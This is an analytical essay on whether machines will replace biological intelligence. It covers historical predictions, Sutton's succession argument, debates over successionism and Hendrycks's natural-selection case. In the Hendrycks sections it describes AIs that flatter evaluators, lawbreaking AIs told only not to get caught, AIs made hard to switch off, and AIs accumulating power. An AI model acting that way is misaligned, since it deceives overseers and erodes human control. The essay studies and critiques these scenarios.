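# Will machines replace biological intelligence in the long run, and is it useful to think that far ahead?

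## What the claim says and what it does not

People have predicted since at least 1863 that machines will replace humans as the leading intellects on Earth. Some forecasters expect this within decades, while others think it could take centuries or more. They also disagree sharply over whether it would be a disaster or something like children taking over from their parents. The subject draws on computer science, evolutionary biology, economics and astronomy. It is also unclear whether anyone can know enough about so distant a future for thinking about it to be useful.

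In *Not Machines Plural, Machine Singular* (2015), an essay for the website Edge, TED curator Chris Anderson asked whether *Homo sapiens* will plausibly be the dominant intelligent force on Earth in a thousand years, or a footnote, remembered as the species that gave rise to intelligence. He found human dominance "incredibly unlikely", but he did not expect machines to wipe people out. He argued that intelligence grows through connection, since a society can be smarter than any of its members, so intelligent machines would have reason to draw on whatever humans can contribute. People would become part of one enormous brain made up of humans and machines, and their share of it would slowly shrink.

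The question is useful partly because it is poorly framed. Humans could lose their dominance and still live in large numbers, with their own cities and laws, which would be an important difference from extinction. A pandemic could kill everyone before any machine could take over, leaving nothing dominant. If people merge with machines, as Anderson expects, it is unclear which of his two answers would be correct.

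### Ability, power and disappearance

Anderson's question combines three claims. The first, about *ability*, is that machines will do intellectual work better than any biological brain. The extreme case is superintelligence, a system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work, including persuading, planning and running a company as well as chess and algebra. The second, about *power*, is that machines will make most of the decisions that shape events and control most of the resources. The third, about *disappearance*, is that biological minds will cease to exist.

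Machines surpassing humans in intelligence, machines taking power, and humans disappearing are separate outcomes, and any one could happen without the others. Physicists are generally better at physics than the officials who fund them, but the officials still decide what gets built. Humans have had almost complete power over horses for thousands of years, and there are still plenty of horses. Neanderthals, by contrast, died out. Humans could also disappear for reasons unrelated to machines, such as an asteroid impact.

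From here on, "replacement" means that machines, instead of biological brains, do most of the thinking that shapes events and hold most of the power. The definition leaves open whether humans survive. "Succession" is the passing of power to machines or to machine-enhanced humans, whether by force, drift or consent. "Successionism" is the view that succession would be good and that people should welcome it or help it along. Whether succession will happen and whether it would be good are separate questions, so a person can think it nearly certain and still dread it.

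None of the three claims requires machines to be conscious. Sam Ginn disagrees, at least about power. In *To become truly intelligent, machines depend on human ingenuity*, he calls the moment when machines overtake us "purely a matter of time", but argues that they will first need consciousness and intentions of their own, because humans rose by consciously applying what they knew. His evidence is that brains use a lot of energy on conscious experience, which evolution would have eliminated if it did nothing. That may be a fair point about how brains work, but it does not show that a machine couldn't get the same results another way.

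The best-known arguments for replacement reach different conclusions. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, compares brains with digital computers and draws a conclusion about ability. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of machines that learn by trial and error, argues that power will pass to machines because the most intelligent agents will gather resources over time. Brian Tomasik and Dan Hendrycks also make arguments about power, based on competition and natural selection, though Hendrycks considers disappearance a real danger too. The gradual disempowerment argument, in which people lose their say in economies and states without any revolt by machines, is mainly about power. The historian of astronomy Steven Dick and the astronomer Martin Rees consider civilizations in general. In *Bringing Culture to Cosmos*, Dick suggests that we may live in a universe that has already "evolved beyond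 flesh and blood intelligence". This comes closest to a claim of disappearance, although strictly it concerns only who the main intellects are.

### Butler, Turing and Moravec

The English writer Samuel Butler read Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* while living in New Zealand. As *Babbage Meets Darwin* recounts, he then wrote several pieces for *The Press*, a Christchurch newspaper. One of them, *Darwin Among the Machines*, appeared on 13 June 1863 under the name Cellarius. In it, Butler treated machinery as a new kingdom of life descended from the lever, shaped by its usefulness to people as plants and animals are shaped by natural selection. He argued that people were giving machines ever more power to regulate themselves, and that this power would one day serve machines as intellect had served humans. Humans would then be to machines what horses and dogs are to humans. He thought humans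 would live rather well, because machines would need people to feed them, repair them and above all breed them. He acknowledged that this dependence would last only until machines could reproduce on their own, but he thought that day was very remote.

It is unclear how seriously Butler meant this. He reworked the idea in his novel *Erewhon*, and in a letter to Darwin, *From Samuel Butler 11 May 1872*, he explained that the chapter on machines was only an exercise in defending an absurd proposition with a little ingenuity and distortion. The reasoning may still be good, but Butler is a poor example of someone who sincerely predicted that machines would replace biological intelligence.

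Alan Turing, who had worked out the theory of the general-purpose computer, argued in a May 1951 BBC talk, *Can Digital Computers Think?*, that a suitably programmed computer could behave like a brain if the brain is a kind of calculating machine. His reason was that a digital computer is universal, meaning that with the right programme and enough storage it can imitate any other calculating machine. Turing listed possible objections. A brain's behaviour might be impossible to predict by calculation, even in principle, as the physicist Arthur Eddington had argued from quantum mechanics. The computer would also have to be much larger than existing ones, and Turing guessed at least a hundred times the size of the Manchester machine of his day. Nobody knew what programme to write, though he was inclined to think that someone would find it.

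Turing then asked where humans would be if a machine could think better than they do. He said people would feel "greatly humbled" even if they kept such machines subservient, for instance by switching off the power at strategic moments. In that case the machines would surpass humans in ability without having power over them. Pigs or rats might in theory overtake us too, he said, but we expect that to take several million years, whereas the danger from machines, if it came at all, would almost certainly come within the next millennium. He was estimating when this would happen if it did, and gave no probability that it would. In another talk from about the same time, he discussed machines gaining power. He said they would not die and could sharpen their wits on one another, so at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control", as in *Erewhon*.

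Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, described how machines could outgrow the dependence on people that had comforted Butler. In *Mind Children* (1988), he observed that humans pass on both genes and culture, and that culture grows faster and is increasingly stored outside our bodies, in libraries and computers. Culture still needs people to carry it on. Once machines can maintain, reproduce and improve themselves, however, culture can pass from machine to machine, completing what Moravec called a "genetic takeover". He called the resulting world "postbiological", a word that now describes a civilization whose main intellects are no longer living organisms.

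Moravec also gave dates. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface* (1998), he recalled predicting in *Mind Children* that ten-thousand-dollar personal computers would reach humanlike performance in forty years, or by about 2028. In the new book, he predicted the same for thousand-dollar machines by about 2038. He admitted one big miss, his prediction of household robots, which had not arrived, and judged his time scale "probably too bold in the short run and too timid in the long run".

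Moravec was less consistent about whether humans would disappear. In a 1995 interview with *Wired*, kept in Elon University's collection of predictions, he said that robots would no more mean our extinction than a new generation of children means the extinction of its parents. But parents do die, and their children, unlike robots, are human. Three years later, in his synopsis *Preview of a new book by Hans Moravec*, he granted that robots could quite quickly "displace us from existence". He was not much alarmed, since he regarded them as our progeny, and he thought we should "bow out when we can no longer contribute". He based the forecast on incentives, because each step towards intelligent robots benefits the people who make and use them, but he based the recommendation on the idea that robots are our children. A reader can accept the argument about incentives without accepting that idea.

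### Three meanings of "inevitable"

Butler wrote that the upshot was "simply a question of time" and that no truly philosophic mind could doubt it. Taken literally, this means the outcome is inevitable in the strongest sense, certain whatever else happens. That is very hard to defend, because nobody can rule out a war or a plague that kills everyone before the machines are ready.

Most careful writers attach a condition to the claim. Moravec called intelligent machines a near-term inevitability "barring cataclysms". In a question-and-answer session organised by The Conversation, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, then director of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, said that biological brains are "unlikely to be the final stage of intelligence" and that only a catastrophe that destroyed us first could prevent machines from surpassing them. He thought human-level machine intelligence was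 very likely, with superintelligence soon after, assuming "that scientific and technological progress continues". He said he had no strong opinion about the date.

The claim depends heavily on the assumption that progress continues. Progress might stop because civilization collapses or because people decide to stop it, and the claim doesn't address whether they could. Similarly, a city that keeps pumping out its groundwater faster than rain refills it will certainly run dry, but it can also stop pumping.

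A thing can also be called inevitable if nobody has the practical power to prevent it. This claim is more about politics and incentives than about brains or computers, and Mechanize, a company working on the automation of labour, uses it to argue against proposals for a ban. Butler made a version of it too. He ended his letter by calling for the destruction of every machine, and added that if this proved impossible, it would only show that "our servitude has commenced in good earnest". But being unable to do without something does not mean being under its control. People could not give up agriculture without mass starvation, but it does not follow that wheat governs them. And even if people could not destroy all machines, they might still be able to refrain from building one particular kind.

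### How long the long run is

Moravec's dates are on a scale of decades, as is a survey Bostrom cited in which leading AI researchers gave even odds of human-level machine intelligence by 2050. That survey predates the AI systems now in use. The speed of research matters a great deal over decades, but much less over Turing and Anderson's thousand years. A fifty-year ban on the technology would be an extraordinary political feat, yet it would cover only five percent of that time, so the long-run outcome depends on whether anything would stop development permanently.

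A hazard rate is the chance that an event happens in a given year, if it has not happened before. An absorbing state is a condition that, once reached, is never left. Even a small yearly chance of entering an absorbing state can therefore decide the distant future. Extinction is the standard example, although Moravec suggested that robots might resurrect us. Rule by machines is a less clear case, since it could break down while people were still around to take over.

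Natural disasters might drive humanity extinct before machines could replace it, and there is a good estimate of how likely that is. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, began from the fact that *Homo sapiens* has lasted at least 200,000 years. If the yearly risk of extinction is a constant μ, the chance of surviving *t* years is e^(−μt). At a rate of 1 in 14,000 a year, the chance of lasting 200,000 years would have been around one in a million, so the true natural rate is almost certainly lower than that, and probably below 1 in 87,000. Over Anderson's thousand years, these limits put the chance of natural extinction below roughly 7 percent and 1 percent respectively. Only a species that has survived can make this calculation, which might make the risk look lower than it is, but correcting for this barely changed the bound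 unless they assumed that observers could hardly have appeared any earlier than they did. The bound covers only natural dangers of the kind our ancestors also faced, not nuclear war, engineered diseases or AI itself.

Even without machines, *Homo sapiens* would be unlikely to hold its place for a million years. The table of species lifespans in May (2012), in *Q&A*, gives mammals an average of about 1 million years, and 1 to 2 million for those of the Cenozoic, the last 66 million years. *Parting ways*, a 2026 paper on when the human and chimpanzee lines separated, uses 1.6 to 2.3 million. Among our own relatives, *Homo habilis* lasted some 700,000 years and *Homo erectus* over 1.7 million. May also notes that some species end by evolving into another species rather than dying out, as the small early ancestors of the horse did. If machines do not replace us over such a span, then something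 else probably will, or we will die out without a successor.

The longest timescale in regular use is how long Earth will stay fit for life, usually put at about a billion years. Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, cite that figure alongside the mammal one when they estimate how many years of life would be lost to extinction. A population of ten billion lasting 1.6 million years would live 1.6 × 10^16 years in total. Earth's limit comes from the Sun, which is slowly brightening. Warmer rain dissolves rock faster, which removes carbon dioxide from the air, so plants may run out of carbon dioxide before they overheat. A 1982 calculation gave plants only 100 million years, but a later figure of 0.9 billion became the usual estimate. Haqq-Misra and Wolf (2026), in *Maximum Lifetime of the Vegetative Biosphere*, used a three-dimensional climate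 model and found that plant life could last up to about 1.8 billion years, provided that some plants can live on very little carbon dioxide or that rocks take up less of it than most studies assume.

Animals may have less time than plants. Ozaki and Reinhard (2021), in *The future life span of Earth's oxygenated atmosphere*, expect oxygen to stay above 1 percent of its present level for another 1.08 billion years, give or take 0.14 billion. Mammals need far more oxygen than that, while computers need none. But these estimates all assume that no one intervenes to keep Earth habitable. *Retaining Earth's Habitability Beyond the Life of the Sun* (2026) examines engineering projects, possible under known physics, that would keep it habitable much longer.

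## Richard Sutton's four-step argument for succession

Richard Sutton's argument contains no dates, so it doesn't depend on any of these estimates. Sutton won the 2024 Turing Award, computer science's equivalent of the Nobel Prize, for his work on reinforcement learning, the technical name for learning by trial and error. In September 2025 he appeared on the podcast of Dwarkesh Patel, in an episode titled *Richard Sutton*, and said that succession "to digital intelligence or augmented humans is inevitable". He gave four steps:

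1. No government or organisation runs the world, and there is no consensus about how to run it.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at human level, and will reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

Sutton thought all four steps were "clear and sure to happen", and Patel agreed with them. Sutton does not expect chatbots to be the successors, so pointing out their faults does not refute the argument. He regards large language models as a dead end because, in his view, they imitate what people say and don't learn from the consequences of their own actions.

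### Does the conclusion follow?

A chain of four steps is less certain than any one of them. If each step has a 90 percent chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true is about 66 percent. Each step would need a 99 percent chance to bring the total up to 96 percent. But succession could also happen if a step failed, so these figures are a minimum for the chance of succession. For example, a world government might decide to hand power to machines, which would make the first step false without keeping humans in charge.

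The first step is meant to explain why nobody will stop the research. It describes the world in 2025, but it has to stay true until the research succeeds, which could take a long time if that happens only "eventually". Before then, a singleton (a single top-level authority that can prevent any challenge to itself) might form, or states might agree on a ban without one. Mechanize's case against a ban supports this step, and the campaigns for a ban challenge it.

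The second step is stronger than Sutton needs. Evolution produced brains without any understanding, and engineers might train a superintelligence with only a rough idea of why it works. Hinton's comparison of brains with digital computers supports the third step because it gives reasons to think that intelligence need not stop at the human level. Dick and Rees apply similar reasoning to civilizations elsewhere, which may have had far longer to pass that level.

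### From intelligence to power

I would expect most of the disagreement to be about the fourth step.

Sutton prefers the computer scientist John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals", which makes the fourth step close to a truism. Something very good at achieving goals will tend to collect money, land and allies, because they help with almost any goal. But that ability also depends on a body, a bank account, the legal right to own things, and other people's willingness to do as you ask, and a brilliant prisoner has few of these.

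Human history only partly supports the step from intelligence to power. The cleverest people seldom rule, and power more often goes to those who inherit it, command soldiers or win elections. Sutton told Patel that most people have no influence over who controls the atom bombs or the nation states. He meant that most people have less to lose than they think, but those who do control the bombs and states are also examples of people who hold power without an obvious lead in intelligence.

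The comparison between species seems to support Sutton's argument much better. Chimpanzees' survival depends on what humans decide, and human survival has never depended on chimpanzees. A superintelligence would presumably differ from us by more than a clever person differs from a dull one, so the comparison between species is probably the closer one.

It is less clear that individual intelligence gave humans this position. Patel brought up the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who argues that nobody could work out alone how to hunt a seal in the Arctic, from making the bait to preparing the meat so that it isn't poisonous. People copy their elders and make small improvements, which build up over generations. Sutton agreed, but called this "a small thing on top of basic trial-and-error learning", and said that understanding a squirrel would take us almost all the way to understanding human intelligence.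 He meant how much science has to explain, not how clever squirrels are. Still, if the two kinds of mind are mostly alike, the huge difference in power must come largely from this cultural learning.

So it matters whether AIs could pool what they know. Sutton thinks they might do this very well, since an AI could send a copy of itself to study Indonesia, say, and then absorb what the copy had learned. But this would expose the AI to a risk that human students don't face. Sutton warns that the imported knowledge could contain viruses or hidden goals, and that "you can lose your mind this way".

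AIs would also start out without property, votes or armies, and would have to take these or receive them from people. Tomasik and Hendrycks support the fourth step by arguing that competition favours whoever or whatever is more effective. The gradual disempowerment argument reaches a similar result, but through people handing over one job after another. It doesn't depend on superintelligence, so it could hold even if Sutton's third step failed.

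### Machines or augmented humans

Sutton allows "AI-enabled, augmented humans" as successors, which makes his conclusion much weaker than the claim that machines will replace biological intelligence, and easier to defend. A prime minister who consults an AI before every decision might count as AI-enabled, and so might someone whose mind runs almost entirely on hardware. Machines would clearly be doing most of the thinking only in the second case.

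The four steps don't establish which of these to expect. If the owners of AI systems keep control of them, the extra power goes to the owners, who may be ordinary biological people. To conclude that machines will replace people, Sutton needs a further premise, that the biological partner will become a hindrance and that people working with AI will lose out to AI systems working without them. He didn't argue for this premise, though it may well be true.

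### Sutton's case for welcoming it

Sutton also encouraged people to "think positively" about succession, for reasons separate from his four-step argument. People have tried for thousands of years to understand their own minds, so he would count doing so as a triumph for science and the humanities. He also thinks succession is important on the scale of the universe, because it would end the age of replication and begin an "age of design".

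Sutton calls plants, animals and people replicators because they can make more of their kind without understanding how that kind works. Parents, for example, produce intelligent children without knowing what intelligence is. Designers understand what they build, so they can change it in different ways and at different speeds. In the age of design, AIs would design further AIs. Sutton places this age last of four great stages: dust gathers into stars, stars make planets, planets give rise to life, and life gives rise to designed entities.

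This fits badly with the kind of AI he favours. In the same conversation he said that methods relying on human knowledge had repeatedly lost to methods that learn from experience and computation. The makers of such a system would understand its learning rule but might have little idea what it had learned, much like parents. And the AIs he imagined sending copies of themselves around the planet would still be replicating. Even if he is right about the four stages, their order doesn't show that later stages are morally better, just as stars forming after dust didn't make the universe morally better.

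Sutton also said that we can choose whether to see AIs as our offspring and celebrate their achievements, or as strangers and be horrified. Patel replied that kinship wouldn't settle the matter, because the Nazis were human too, and we would worry about handing power to the next generation if we expected them to be Nazis. Sutton answered that humanity's record is poor, so he is open to change. Patel pointed out that the Bolshevik Revolution was also a change, and that a Russian unhappy with the tsar would have been wise to ask what kind of change it would be. He suggested giving AIs good values, as parents try to do with children, without planning their whole lives. Sutton doubted that there are universal values, but added that any change should be "voluntary rather than imposed on people".

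That condition is hard to reconcile with his four steps. If nobody can prevent succession, people who object to it will have it imposed on them. Sutton argues that succession is unstoppable because there is no world consensus, but the same lack of consensus makes it very difficult for humanity to consent to it.

He had earlier been blunter. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* quotes him as saying that AIs might "displace us from existence", the same words Moravec had used, and that we should not resist. He told a reporter for Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024) that biological extinction was "not the point", because our understanding and consciousness "can go on without meat humans". Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, replied that this was "playing dice with humanity's future". Sutton's consolation does require a gamble, because consciousness would not go on if the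 successors felt nothing.

### Why "it will happen" does not mean "it is good"

Sutton would need a premise such as "whatever is bound to happen is good" to get from predicting succession to approving of it. Death is a counterexample, because it is about as certain as anything can be and we still pay doctors to delay it and make it less painful.

If nobody can prevent succession, people would do better to try to influence which kind they get, and Sutton accepts that some kinds would be bad. Inevitability is therefore a reason to be selective about succession, but not to celebrate it. It is also odd to urge people to welcome something that will happen whatever they do, and if their attitude can affect whether it happens, it isn't inevitable.

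A case for successionism therefore needs an ethical argument. The philosopher Derek Shiller gave one in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017). He argues that if we can give future generations a much better world by making a fairly small sacrifice, we have a strong moral reason to do it. He supposes we will be able to make artificial creatures with whatever physical and mental traits we choose. Since they could have better lives than ours, he concludes that we should engineer our own extinction and leave the planet's resources to them. Unlike Sutton, Shiller treats succession as a choice rather than something that will happen anyway.

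His argument depends on artificial creatures having lives that can go well or badly. If they had no experiences, humanity would have died out for nothing, and nobody would be left to correct the mistake. Many people would also deny that the end of their families and cultures is a small loss. Those who hold a person-affecting view, on which only effects on people who exist or will exist anyway count morally, would reject the trade because the artificial creatures lose nothing if nobody makes them. And someone who accepts Shiller's principle could still make happy machines while leaving humans a share of the planet. Human extinction follows from the principle only if leaving humans that share matters less than the better lives it could support.

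### Why the idea spreads, and what it covers

Jan Kulveit, in *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, argues that such views might spread whether or not they are true, because thinking about AI is painful and people adopt ideas that relieve the pain. Someone who builds AI while believing it could be disastrous has trouble seeing himself as a good person. People also dread extinction, feel sad about becoming obsolete, want to be on the winning side, and have learned from the past few centuries that technology usually makes life better. Successionism resolves all of this by presenting the builder as a hero and the outcome as a happy one. It can draw on existing ideas, including contempt for human failings, the campaign to extend moral concern to more beings, and the comparison of AIs to children that Moravec and Sutton both use.

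Kulveit predicts that the pressure will be strongest among people close to AI development. There is a little evidence for this in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* (Connor Williams, 2026), which cites the writer Ruxandra Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the AI safety community supports handing control to an AI, with more support inside AI companies. But this is one person's estimate, and people who already liked the idea may have been more likely to take jobs in AI.

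Explaining why people believe something doesn't show that it is false. One commenter on Kulveit's post objected that he had speculated about his opponents' psychology before answering them, and that someone could write a very similar post about people who worry about AI safety. In an appendix, Kulveit does give direct objections that don't depend on his psychological explanation. He accuses successionists of defending the modest claim that some future succession might be desirable, then treating it as support for whatever succession we are likely to get if we do nothing. He also argues that most people want their children to inherit the future, so successionists could get their way only by force or trickery.

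The journalist Sigal Samuel brought the subject to a wider audience in a 2026 article for Vox. In a passage that Émile Torres (2026) quotes in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, she defines AI successionists as people who regard AI as "our rightful heir" and would hand over the world even if humans went extinct. She says they think it wrong even to align AIs with human values, which most AI companies aim to do, since the AIs could become our moral superiors. Samuel also discussed with the podcast host Sean Illing how the vision borrows from old religious ideas about salvation, and why worshipping AI is dangerous. The religious parallel may explain the vision's appeal, though it has the same limits as Kulveit's psychological explanation.

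Torres, a philosopher and critic of Silicon Valley, thinks Samuel's label is too narrow, and separates three positions:

- AI successionists want newly built AIs to displace humans, much as an invasive species takes over an island.
- Others want transformed humans, with enhanced bodies or minds uploaded to computers, to replace the biological species.
- Supporters of coexistence want such posthumans to exist alongside ordinary people.

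Torres considers coexistence implausible, because posthumans would have no use for people who took up valuable resources. This conclusion is hasty, since humans look after many animals and old buildings that they have no practical use for, although they do so on their own terms and have destroyed many others. The distinction is still useful for reading Sutton, because it shows that his "augmented humans" are not necessarily the safe option, since biological people could die out under them too.

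Some public figures' views on succession are unclear. Torres (2025), in *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*, describes an interview in which the investor Peter Thiel hesitated at length when asked whether he would prefer the human race to endure. He eventually said yes, then said he wanted people to be able to change their hearts, minds and whole bodies. His hesitation is weak evidence of what he believes, and his answer is compatible with coexistence.

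### The dispute of autumn 2026

Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man* recounts that on 3 August 2014 Elon Musk tweeted that he hoped "we're not just the biological boot loader" for digital superintelligence. A boot loader is a small program that loads a computer's main system at startup and is not needed after that. On 5 October 2026 Musk posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars "is a great success condition for a biological bootloader".

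Torres (2026), in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, collected the reactions. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thought Musk was ready to replace humans with machines, and Dean Ball of OpenAI also read the post as a claim about a successor species. The wording also allows a milder reading, and IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) noted that Musk was still warning about the risks of AI. Musk described much the same future in both posts, first as something to fear and then as a success, so the forecast alone does not settle whether that future would be good.

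People in the industry have long linked predicting succession with approving of it. Webb Wright (2026), in *In Silicon Valley, the End of Humanity*, traced the link to a 1987 essay in which Moravec looked forward to machines "in whom we can take pride". Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, found a gloomier version. An employee of a large AI lab told her that he didn't prefer rule by an AI, which he hoped would be benevolent, but that nobody could now stop superintelligence and he saw no other option. He said it was still much better than everyone dying. His position is more reasonable than calling the inevitable good, since he was choosing the lesser of two evils, but it depends on his belief that there are only two options.

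The heads of AI companies took up the argument publicly on 25 November. Madison Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios on their clash over whether humans should willingly step aside for AI. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, responded the same day. He called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and said that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" (Amanda Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). Alexandr Wang of Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI had also warned against a handover or a loss of human control, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026).

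Williams was not persuaded by the denial and argued on 5 December that it was reasonable to infer support for a handover from Amodei's own writing, and that other Anthropic leaders had been much more explicit. He also called the idea extremely unpopular with the public. If he is right about that, a near-term handover would not meet Sutton's own requirement that it be voluntary.

Castro treats whether machines should govern people as a separate question from whether they should do more of people's work, analysis and decision-making. Amodei clearly rejected government by machines, but his company already delegates work to them. The Straits Times reported that Claude wrote over 90 percent of the company's codebase in September. Executives who sincerely oppose a handover can keep delegating because a company that refuses to may fall behind its rivals.

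## Competition and natural selection: Brian Tomasik and Dan Hendrycks

Some forecasts treat humans and machines as two competing species. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, an essay he wrote mostly in 2014 and later revised, Brian Tomasik thought it "nearly inevitable" that digital intelligence would eventually leave biological humans "in the dust" if technological progress continued. He was less sure how soon, and put the chance of human-level AI within about 300 years at roughly 75 percent, barring major disasters.

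He gave two reasons. One is that the history of life consists of one species outcompeting another, over and over again. The other is ecology's competitive exclusion principle, which he took to mean that a species with "even the slightest advantage" over a competitor will dominate in the long run. He concluded that either humans or machines will end up as the most intelligent beings on the planet.

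The history of life is less one-sided than that. Bacteria existed long before animals and still live almost everywhere, including inside animals. Mammals spread after an asteroid impact killed off the large dinosaurs, so they owed their success more to luck than to competition. The argument therefore depends mostly on the ecological principle.

### When one species drives out another

The Soviet biologist Georgii Gause tested the principle in the 1930s on *Paramecium*, a single-celled pond organism. Two species, *P. aurelia* and *P. caudatum*, each did well alone in a tube with bacteria to eat. When he put them in the same tube, *P. caudatum* died out. But *P. caudatum* survived alongside a third species, *P. bursaria*, because one fed mainly on bacteria in the open water and the other on yeast at the bottom.

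The principle therefore applies only when two species occupy the same niche, meaning that they make their living in the same way, and the same resource limits the numbers of both. The environment must also stay steady long enough for one species to displace the other. Dozens of species of microscopic algae share the same seawater and the same few nutrients, and one explanation is that conditions keep changing before any one species can displace the rest.

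A standard textbook equation shows how large an advantage has to be. If *N*₁ and *N*₂ are the numbers of the two species, the first grows at the rate

*r*₁*N*₁ × (1 − (*N*₁ + *aN*₂)/*K*₁),

where *r*₁ is its growth rate when there is plenty of room and *K*₁ is the largest population its environment could support if it lived alone. The number *a* measures overlap. It is 1 if a member of the second species uses up as much of what the first needs as one of its own members would, and 0 if the two don't affect each other. The second species has a matching equation with its own overlap, *b*. Both survive if *a* is less than *K*₁/*K*₂ and *b* is less than *K*₂/*K*₁.

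A slight advantage is decisive only when the two species need exactly the same things. In that case *a* and *b* are both 1, and the species with the larger *K* wins however small the difference, which is the situation Tomasik describes. If *a* and *b* are both a half, the weaker species survives unless the stronger one's *K* is more than twice as large.

Being the most intelligent species is a rank, though, not a niche. Only one species can hold that rank by definition, and others can survive without it, as octopuses do. The competitive exclusion principle threatens people's power or survival only if people and machines depend on the same resources.

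### Whether people and machines share a niche

People need farmland and fresh water for food, while computers need electricity, metals and cooling. These needs partly overlap. For example, a solar farm can take the place of a wheat field, and a data centre can draw on the same river as a town. Machines could work in deserts or in space, where people can hardly live, and that would reduce the overlap.

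The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels warn that any system that copies itself efficiently will sooner or later divert resources that people need to survive, according to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's summary of their April 2026 paper. This holds if the copying never stops, because a population that keeps growing fills empty places first and then moves into occupied ones. But it doesn't hold for machines whose numbers people limit or that have no tendency to multiply.

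In decision-making roles, the work that people and machines compete for overlaps almost entirely. A company decides once whether to build a factory, and if a program makes that decision, a manager doesn't have to. A small but steady advantage in cost or quality could determine whether a person or a machine fills such a role. Constant change in markets doesn't protect people either, because change helps the weaker competitor survive only if it sometimes gives that competitor the advantage, and machines may adapt faster than people.

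But unlike Gause's *P. caudatum*, a manager who loses a role to a program doesn't die. People, again unlike the paramecia, can also reserve roles for themselves, for example by passing a law that only a human may sentence someone to prison. So competitive exclusion gives some support to the claim about power, if people leave most important roles open to whoever performs best. It gives much less support to the claim that people will disappear.

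### Lewontin's conditions applied to AI

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) focuses more on competition among AI systems. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour. He concludes that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish, even if some developers succeed in building unselfish ones.

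An agent is "selfish" in the technical sense used here if it behaves in ways that spread its own information, often at others' expense, whether or not it intends to. For example, male lions often kill cubs that other males have fathered, which makes the mother ready to mate sooner. The lions don't intend to spread their genes, but a gene for kindness to all cubs would soon become rare.

Hendrycks relies on three conditions that the geneticist Richard Lewontin set out in 1970. Wherever all three hold, natural selection takes place, whether or not the things involved are alive:

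1. Variation: individuals differ in their traits.
2. Heredity, which Hendrycks calls retention: later individuals resemble the earlier ones they came from.
3. Differential success: some variants spread faster than others.

Hendrycks expects variation because there will be many AI systems. An army and an advertising agency want different things from an AI, and groups of specialists tend to outperform groups whose members are all alike. If a single system pulled so far ahead that it had no competitors, this condition would fail, but he thinks gradual progress by many developers is more likely.

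Heredity is the easiest condition to meet, because selection requires only some resemblance between one version and the next. Developers copy a model, adjust it for a new purpose or train a new one to imitate it. Even when they train a model from scratch, they reuse designs and data that worked before.

Differential success is already visible, since people adopt some AI systems and abandon others. A system can spread by being useful or merely by seeming useful. Hendrycks notes that people who try to reward an AI for being right actually reward it for saying what they *think* is right, which could teach it to flatter them. He also compares an AI that is easy to switch off with one so built into a company's daily work that switching it off would be a nuisance. The second is more likely to still be running in ten years, whether or not it has any desire to survive.

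### How competition could select for selfishness

In Hendrycks's account, competition among companies and among armies does most of the selecting. In his fictional illustration, companies first use AI to draft emails, and people check the results. After months without a mistake, the checking looks like a waste of money and the companies drop it. They start to give the AI broad goals, such as running a whole marketing campaign, along with access to bank accounts and the power to hire and fire. Companies that hold back lose business to their competitors.

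In that story, some companies tell their AI never to break the law, and others tell it only not to get caught. The second kind of AI may rarely break the law, but it always has at least as many options as the first. On average it therefore earns more, and more companies copy it, so dishonest AI can spread without anyone setting out to build it.

Hendrycks cites the history of AI as evidence that competition erodes safety. He compares Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, with AlphaZero, a later program that taught itself to play. Deep Blue followed explicit rules that people could inspect. AlphaZero played far better, but its makers understood much less of what it did. The comparison shows that developers gave up transparency for performance, but not that the systems became more selfish, since AlphaZero has no more interest in its own survival than Deep Blue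 had.

Evolution sometimes produces altruism too, mostly where animals help relatives or others who can return the favour. Hendrycks thinks neither kind of altruism would lead AIs to help people much. Selfish humans still depend on other humans to get what they want, whereas advanced AIs might eventually need nothing from us. He adds that millions of AI generations might pass within one human lifetime.

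Hendrycks proposes three kinds of countermeasure. Developers could carefully design AIs' motivations. They could also constrain AIs internally and inspect them for deception. Institutions could reward cooperation through regulation and an "AI Leviathan", named after the all-powerful sovereign that Thomas Hobbes thought necessary to keep the peace. Worldwide coordination could in principle remove the competition that drives the process, though he says it would have to be unprecedented.

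Hendrycks opposes successionism. He finds the views of people like Sutton "deeply alarming" and accuses many who share them of confusing evolution with progress. He argues that evolution would not even be good for the AIs, since it could leave them in permanent conflict with one another.

### What a 1 percent advantage does

*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) sets out the arithmetic behind the third condition. A variant's share after one round of selection is its old share multiplied by its copying rate and divided by the population's average copying rate. Suppose one AI variant makes 1.01 copies for every copy another makes. If the two start out equally common, the faster one's share after *t* generations is 1.01^*t* / (1 + 1.01^*t*).

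| Generations | Faster variant | Slower variant | Faster variant, if it starts as one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0.0001% |
| 100 | 73% | 27% | 0.0003% |
| 1,000 | 99.995% | 0.005% | 2% |
| 2,000 | almost 100% | almost none | 99.8% |

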